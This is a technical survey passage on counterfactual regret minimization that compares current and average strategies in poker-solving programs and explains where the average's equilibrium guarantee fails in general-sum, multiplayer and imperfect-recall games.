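Researchers still use table-based CFR. Li and Huang describe it as the standard for checking approximations and as the inner loop of programs that solve part of a game during play. On a graphics processor, their solver takes 0.397 ms per iteration for a no-limit hold'em endgame with 83,040 information sets, or about four seconds for 10,000 iterations. A program can therefore use the exact average for a problem of that size.

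### What well-known programs play

Cepheus, the program with which Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em in 2015, plays the current strategy of CFR+. They skipped computing and storing the average because they had observed that the current strategy's exploitability regularly fell towards zero during a run, unlike that of CFR's current strategy. They did not base this choice on a theorem.

DeepStack, a 2017 program for no-limit hold'em, re-solves a small part of the game each time it acts. It plays the average strategy from that calculation, leaving the early iterations out of the average because their strategies are still poor. The game trees it solves are small enough that the memory needed to store an average matters little.

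Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, computed a strategy before play and kept a running average for the first betting round only. For the later rounds, which have far more information sets, it saved copies of the current strategy at intervals and averaged those, so it didn't need to hold a second table in working memory. With six players, even an exact average would not have been guaranteed to approximate an equilibrium, as it is in two-player zero-sum games.

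ReBeL, a 2020 program that combines search with learned values, stops each search at a random iteration and plays the strategy from that iteration, which amounts to playing the average strategy. This also lets the program carry the chosen strategy's probabilities into the next search without reconciling them with an average.

Nguyen and colleagues report that Obscuro, the program for Fog of War chess, uses predictive CFR+ with alternating updates as its solver. That algorithm has no known general guarantee, even for its average strategy, so Obscuro would not have gained the usual guarantee by choosing the average.

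These programs differ in so many other ways that their success is weak evidence about which output is best. Only experiments that compare several outputs from the same run can isolate the effect of the output.

### Current and average strategies from the same run

Tammelin's 2014 report on CFR+ found that the current strategy converged slowly in poker games with small decks but reportedly did better than the average strategy in limit hold'em. A large deck may help because each player's hand is one of many, so a change at one information set has little effect on the whole game, but this explanation is untested.

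Nguyen and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison in November 2026. They ran six variants of CFR, all with alternating updates, on 15 games, from Kuhn poker to a no-limit hold'em endgame with about 35 billion positions. For each run they measured the current strategy, the uniform average and an average weighted heavily towards late iterations.

On most games, the current strategy and the late-weighted average were both far better than the uniform average, with the late-weighted average usually slightly ahead. The two were close because the exponent that controls the weights falls from 30 to 25 during the run, which puts half of the final weight on roughly the last 2.6% of iterations. Early mistakes therefore affect the late-weighted average almost as little as they affect the current strategy, but averaging can still cancel out short cycles.

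A simple calculation shows why uniform averaging falls behind when the current strategy converges quickly. Suppose the error of one action's probability is 0.9ᵗ at iteration t, always in the same direction. After 200 iterations:

| Output | Error |
|---|---|
| Uniform average | 0.045 |
| Average of the latest half | 0.0000024 |
| Current strategy | 0.0000000007 |

The errors in the first few iterations add up to about 9, and the uniform average only divides that sum by the number of iterations. If the strategies keep circling the equilibrium instead, the comparison reverses.

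Zhang and colleagues tested increasing-regret predictive RM+ and found that most of the current strategies seemed to converge linearly. They also measured the average of the latest half of the iterations. Most of the other algorithms overtook discounted CFR when the runs continued to high precision. Discounted CFR kept a slight lead only in Leduc hold'em, with its average strategy.

Methods that rely on the current strategy seem to do less well in poker than in other games. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a discounted variant was the fastest method on no-limit endgames, although it was less consistent elsewhere. A user who wants a moderately accurate poker strategy may therefore still do best with discounting and an average that gives more weight to later iterations. Someone who needs a very precise solution to a small game may prefer the current strategy of a predictive method.

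### Why these results are not a guarantee

The same study gives a reason not to infer convergence from benchmark results. One of its six algorithms, which multiplies the predicted regrets by 1/3, did very well on the 15 games, finishing first or tied for first in 10 of the 33 comparisons of how many iterations the algorithms needed to reach a given accuracy. But Nguyen and colleagues also found a matrix game on which the current strategy of the same update rule was still far from equilibrium after a billion iterations.

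That game is less exotic than its size suggests. It has 177,702 actions per player, but all except two of each player's actions are copies of a single one, so its payoffs fit in a 3 × 3 table:

| | First column | Second column (177,700 copies) | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row (177,700 copies) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second row | 19 | −1 | −19 |
| Third row | −19 | 2 | −19 |

Copying an action gives a player no new options, but it changes the learning because a uniform first strategy puts almost all its probability on the copies, and their combined regrets far outweigh those of the other actions. Late in the run, the gap of the current pair still swung between about 0.45 and 20, and the lowest points of the cycles had risen slightly since iteration 100 million. The gap of the uniform average kept falling, roughly in proportion to 1/√T. With a multiplier of 1/2, for which convergence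 has been proved, the current strategy reached the limits of numerical precision on the same game.

This is numerical evidence, not a proof that the rule with 1/3 never converges. The researchers searched for a game with this behaviour, so finding one doesn't show that such games are common. Still, a rule can perform well on 15 standard games and very badly elsewhere, and nobody has a test for identifying the bad cases in advance.

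Some published curves also make the current strategy look steadier than it is. Zhang and colleagues plot the smallest gap reached so far, which can never rise. Nguyen and colleagues count a target as reached once either the current strategy or the late-weighted average meets it, even if the gap later rises. Both methods are reasonable for comparing speed, but they measure something closer to the best iterate. On the large game above, a target of 1 would count as reached, although a program that stopped at an unlucky moment would return a strategy pair with a gap near 20.

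Even without a proof of convergence, a solver's final strategies can be checked by measuring their exploitability. Bowling and colleagues had no theorem that CFR+'s current strategy would converge in limit hold'em, but they computed best responses to the final strategy of their program, Cepheus, and found an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, just below their target. That result holds however the strategy was produced. Exact best responses can't be computed in games as large as full no-limit hold'em, so playing the current strategy there relies on experience from smaller games.

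## Where the average loses its guarantee

The guarantee for the average strategies requires that the game has two players, that their payoffs add up to zero, and that neither player forgets anything. People also run CFR on games that don't meet these conditions, such as three-player poker. Players can still have low regret in many of these games, but it implies much less about their average strategies.

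### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose a program records the strategies that all the players used together in each iteration. Before a game it draws one iteration at random, and every player uses their strategy from that same iteration. If no player had positive regret, then for every player i and every fixed alternative σᵢ′,

(1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(σᵗ) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢᵗ)

Here σᵗ lists all the players' strategies at iteration t, and σ₋ᵢᵗ lists everyone's except i's. Joint play that satisfies the inequality is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The inequality rearranges the definition of regret, so it applies to any payoffs and any number of players. If average regrets are at most ε, the inequality holds to within ε.

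*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains coarse correlated equilibrium with a coordinator who draws a combination of actions and recommends to each player their action from it. The players must decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them. A correlated equilibrium also requires that they still want to follow the recommendations after seeing them.

Because of this difference, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include very bad advice. Gibson gives a game with these payoffs to the row player, in which the column player always earns zero:

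| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

The coordinator recommends (A, a) with probability 1/2, (B, b) with probability 1/4 and (C, b) with probability 1/4. The row player earns 1.25 on average by following the advice, while always playing B, the best fixed alternative, would earn only 1. But B earns 1 more than C whichever column the opponent plays, so C is strictly dominated.

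### What separate averages lose

A solver normally returns a separate average for each player. In two-player zero-sum games this is harmless because, as *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows, the separate averages of a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. With other payoffs they may not, as in this game from *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), where the row player's payoff comes first:

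| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| b | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the players alternate between (a, a) and (b, b). Each earns 0.5 on average, more than any fixed action would have earned, so both regrets are negative. Each pair is also a Nash equilibrium. But if the players independently follow their average strategies, each chooses both actions with equal probability, so they mismatch half the time and earn −0.25 each on average. Either could gain 0.25 by always playing their preferred action.

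The average can even be a strategy that nobody should ever use. In another of Gibson's games, the column player again always earns zero, and the row player's payoffs are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b). The row player earns 1 every time, so neither player has positive regret. The row player's average strategy plays A and B equally often, which loses 0.5 per game whatever the column player does. Always playing C earns zero, so C strictly dominates the average strategy.

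This example concerns low regret in general. Regret matching would not produce this sequence if it started from uniform strategies, because the column player would never have any regret and would stay uniform, while the row player would switch to C in the second iteration and stay there.

The algebra of the zero-sum proof shows exactly what goes wrong. Let s be the sum of the two players' payoffs. In any two-player game,

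gap of (σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = [R₁(T) + R₂(T)] / T + (mean of s during the run) − s(σ̄₁, σ̄₂)

In the last example, the average regrets are −1 and 0, and s was 1 throughout the run but is −0.5 for the average strategies. The gap is therefore −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The row player earned its payoff through coordination that the separate averages cannot reproduce.

If a coarse correlated equilibrium involves no correlation, the players' separate average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) builds on a condition of this kind, using meta-learning, which trains the learning rule itself.

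### Payoffs that nearly cancel

If s always lies between −δ and δ, the last two terms of the equation add at most 2δ to the gap. When both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium, which is the bound Gibson proves. If s is a nonzero constant, the two terms cancel and add nothing to the gap.

Gibson tested this on 2-1 hold'em, a two-player game with only the first two betting rounds of Texas hold'em and at most one raise per round. He "tilted" the payoffs in two ways. One gave the winner a bonus of up to 35%. The other depended on how the hand ended: if neither player folded, it reduced the loser's loss by the same percentage, and if the loser folded, it took that percentage from the winner. Strategies computed for tilted games can be more aggressive in the normal game. Polaris, the program that won a 2008 match against professionals, used some of these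 strategies.

At a 35% tilt, the theorem allows a player to gain up to 5.6 big blinds per game by switching strategies, even after unlimited training. The averages came much closer to equilibrium than this bound requires, and only the second tilt at 35% clearly stopped them from converging to an equilibrium. The current strategies did not converge even without a tilt, so Gibson generally prefers the average in two-player games.

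### Three or more players

With three players, the proof fails even if the payoffs add up to zero, because a player's payoff is linear in each opponent's probabilities but not in both opponents' probabilities at once. *Regret Minimization in Games* (Gibson, 2014) gives an example in which three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player wins 2 and the others lose 1 each. If all three match, nobody wins or loses.

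Suppose players 2 and 3 alternate between both choosing heads and both choosing tails. If player 1 always chooses heads, they earn 0 and 2 in turn, or 1 on average. The same strategy earns 0 against the separate averages, in which players 2 and 3 each independently choose heads half the time.

The proof still works if all the players' payoffs sum to zero and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player contests, one with each opponent. Payoffs are then linear in the opponents' average strategies. Three-player poker lacks this structure because one player's bet changes the contest between the other two.

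An equilibrium is also less useful with three players, because playing an equilibrium strategy does not by itself guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. In one equilibrium of the heads-or-tails game, player 1 always chooses heads and the others always choose tails, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. If player 2 switches to heads, player 2 still loses 1, but player 1 now loses 1 as well.

### Gibson's case for the current strategy

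The average strategy has no equilibrium guarantee in such games, so Gibson suggests using the current strategy, which at least comes to avoid dominated actions. Suppose one action earns at least m more than another in every iteration. After T iterations, the worse action's total regret is at most the better action's total regret minus mT. Regret matching keeps every action's total regret below Δ√(|A|T), so the worse action's total regret is negative once T exceeds Δ²|A|/m², and regret matching stops playing it.

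In the game where the coordinator recommended C a quarter of the time, m is 1, Δ is 2 and |A| is 3, so RM never plays C after iteration 12. Once players have dropped some actions, other actions may become dominated in the remaining game. Gibson proves that RM eventually drops these "iteratively dominated" actions too, for any number of players.

For example, betting the Queen is iteratively dominated for player 1 in Kuhn poker. Player 2 should never call a bet with the Jack or fold the King. Against a player 2 who avoids both mistakes, betting the Queen loses an average of 0.5 per hand, since the Jack folds and the King calls. Checking the Queen and calling a bet two times in three loses at most 1/3 on average.

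For CFR, the result needs two conditions. The opponents must reach the relevant information sets with at least some fixed probability in a fixed share of the iterations, because otherwise the regrets there stop changing. The fraction of iterations in which some information set has no positive total regret must also go to zero. Under these conditions, the fraction of iterations in which the current strategy plays an iteratively dominated action goes to zero. The average strategy also drops the action, but only in the limit, because it still includes the early iterations. For dominated mixtures, such as the equal mixture of A and B, the theorem covers only the current strategies.

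Avoiding dominated actions is a low standard. For a small Kuhn poker tournament, Gibson entered a strategy that avoids them but otherwise plays at random. He reported in his 2013 paper that it tied with the equilibrium strategies, but the table in his 2014 thesis shows it losing to them by 28 to 56 thousandths of a chip per game. The thesis appears to be right, because a direct calculation gives a loss of 1/18 of a chip, or 56 thousandths, against the equilibrium strategy with γ = 0.

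#### Three-player hold'em

The stronger evidence comes from three-player limit hold'em, which has about 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets. Gibson ran CFR with external sampling on two abstractions that grouped similar hands. Both used 169 groups in the first betting round. The smaller abstraction used 900, 100 and 25 groups in the later rounds, for a total of about 262 million information sets. The larger used twice as many groups in each later round. Not storing the average strategy halves the memory required, so the larger abstraction without the average needed no more memory than the smaller one with it.

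He played the resulting strategies against versions of the programs that won the three-player events at the annual computer poker competition in 2009, 2010 and 2011. On the smaller abstraction, the average needed about ten times as many iterations as the current strategy to play equally well. The current strategy from the larger abstraction eventually beat both.

Gibson then repeated the computation behind his 2012 competition winner, which used an abstract game with 2.5 billion information sets. The average strategy took 20 days to reach a win rate of 25 thousandths of a big blind per game against the same three earlier champions. The current strategy won more than that after 5 days and used half the memory.

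These results support using the current strategy in practice, but winnings against three fixed programs are limited evidence. The comparison also used a uniform average, not one that gave later iterations more weight. Gibson says it is unclear whether the current strategy improved faster because it dropped dominated actions sooner.

### Storing the joint play

A program can keep the guarantee that low regret does provide by recording the players' joint play instead of averaging each player's strategy separately. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (2019) does this with a variant of CFR called CFR-Jr. In each iteration, CFR-Jr converts every player's behavioural strategy into an equivalent mixture of complete plans. It multiplies these mixtures to get a distribution over combinations of plans, then averages the distributions over all iterations. This average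 provably approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in game trees with any number of players and any payoffs.

To use it, the players must all act on the same random draw instead of drawing independently, as they can in the zero-sum case. A coordinator can arrange this for players who agree to it, but a poker program cannot share a draw with its opponents. Gibson therefore questions how useful such an equilibrium would be to someone building a poker program.

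### Players who forget

Perfect recall allows a program to turn an average of several strategies into one behavioural strategy. Gibson's thesis includes a small zero-sum game, originally from Koller and Megiddo, in which this conversion is impossible. Player 1 secretly chooses A or B. Player 2 chooses a or b, forgets that choice, then chooses c or d. Player 1 pays player 2 four chips if the choices are A, a and c, or B, b and d, and nothing otherwise.

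Suppose player 2 plays a and c in one iteration, and b and d in the next. Mixing these two plans equally earns 2 on average, whatever player 1 does. No behavioural strategy can match this mixture. If it plays a with probability x and c with probability y, it needs xy = 1/2 and x(1 − y) = 0, so y = 1 and x = 1/2. But it would then play b and c together half the time, which the mixture never does.

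So no behavioural strategy matches the average. The best one plays both actions with equal probability at each decision and guarantees an expected payoff of only 1. Weighting by the player's own reach probability cannot fix this, because that probability differs between positions in the second information set. In the first iteration, it is 1 at the positions after a and 0 at those after b.

This game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Against any strategy of player 1, one of player 2's two plans earns at least 2, so player 2 would have to earn at least that much in equilibrium. But player 1 has a response to each of player 2's behavioural strategies that limits player 2 to at most 1. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has such an equilibrium is NP-hard.

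CFR can also fail to keep regret low. Suppose one player makes the same two decisions alone and earns 1 for choosing a and c or b and d, and nothing otherwise. If CFR starts from uniform strategies, both actions have the same counterfactual value at each decision, so all the counterfactual regrets stay at zero and the player earns 1/2 on average every iteration. Always playing a and c would earn 1, so the player's true regret grows by 1/2 per iteration.

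#### Forgetting that does no harm

In some games, players forget only information that no longer matters. Gibson describes a poker game in which players roll a private die in each of two betting rounds, and the higher sum wins. A player who remembers only the sum in the second round has imperfect recall, but the individual rolls don't affect the payoffs or what the opponent can observe. CFR still keeps regret low in such "well-formed" games, and in the dice game, forgetting the rolls removes 67% of the entries in the regret table.

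The theorem is about regret, and extending its guarantee to the average strategy takes more care. A player may bet differently after different first rolls, so the player's own reach probability can differ between situations that the game merges. To apply the averaging proof, a program would have to keep separate numerators for those situations. The hold'em abstractions that Gibson used are not well-formed, so even the regret guarantee does not cover them.

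#### Restoring the player's memory

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting a two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall into an equivalent game with perfect recall. The method assumes that players always know how many moves have taken place.

A coordinator can replace the forgetful player, using only information that the player will never forget. At each step, the coordinator specifies an action for every information set the player might be in. In the example with four chips, the coordinator remembers having specified a or b, so it can follow a with c and b with d. CFR and the usual average then work again, and the average corresponds to a mixture of plans in the original game.

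The same method solves games between two teams whose members can agree on a random joint plan beforehand but cannot share their private cards during play. Such a team is like one player who forgets some cards between decisions. The method has to solve a larger version of the game, though. If the original has N positions and at most b actions per decision, the size of the most compact version grows at most in proportion to N(b + 1)^(k + 1), where k measures how much a player can forget. Some growth is hard to avoid because finding these equilibria is NP-hard. In experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small.

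#### Optimizing the current strategy instead

A player who cannot pick a plan at random and follow it throughout the game has to find a good behavioural strategy directly. Averaging behavioural strategies can produce one that is worse than any of them. In the one-player example, the plans "a and c" and "b and d" each earn 1, but averaging their probabilities at each decision gives a strategy that earns 1/2.

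Forgetting can also make randomizing at each decision better than any mixture of plans. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes absentmindedness, in which players do not know whether they have already faced the same situation. Suppose an absentminded driver passes three identical exits and earns 10 for leaving at the third, 1 for passing all three and nothing for leaving earlier. A fixed plan must do the same thing at every exit, so a fixed plan or any mixture of fixed plans earns at most 1. Continuing with probability 20/27 at each exit earns about 1.83 on average.

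*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs regret matching on one-player problems like these and returns the latest strategy. The payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and finding its maximum is NP-hard, so the paper looks for a first-order optimum, where no small change in the probabilities at one information set improves the payoff to first order. Such a point can be far from the best strategy. In the one-player example, the uniform strategy is a first-order optimum but earns only half the maximum.

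On 61 test problems, RM+ reached the required precision in 90% of cases, compared with 72% for gradient descent with the best of four step sizes. AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method, reached it in 98%, but with the best of 27 settings for each problem, whereas RM+ needed no tuning. RM+ matched the best payoff found by any method in 70% of cases and AMSGrad in 61%. Predictive RM+ usually did worse than plain RM+, although it usually does better in zero-sum games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that prediction helps against an opponent who is also learning, but may offer no advantage when a single player is only searching for a better strategy.
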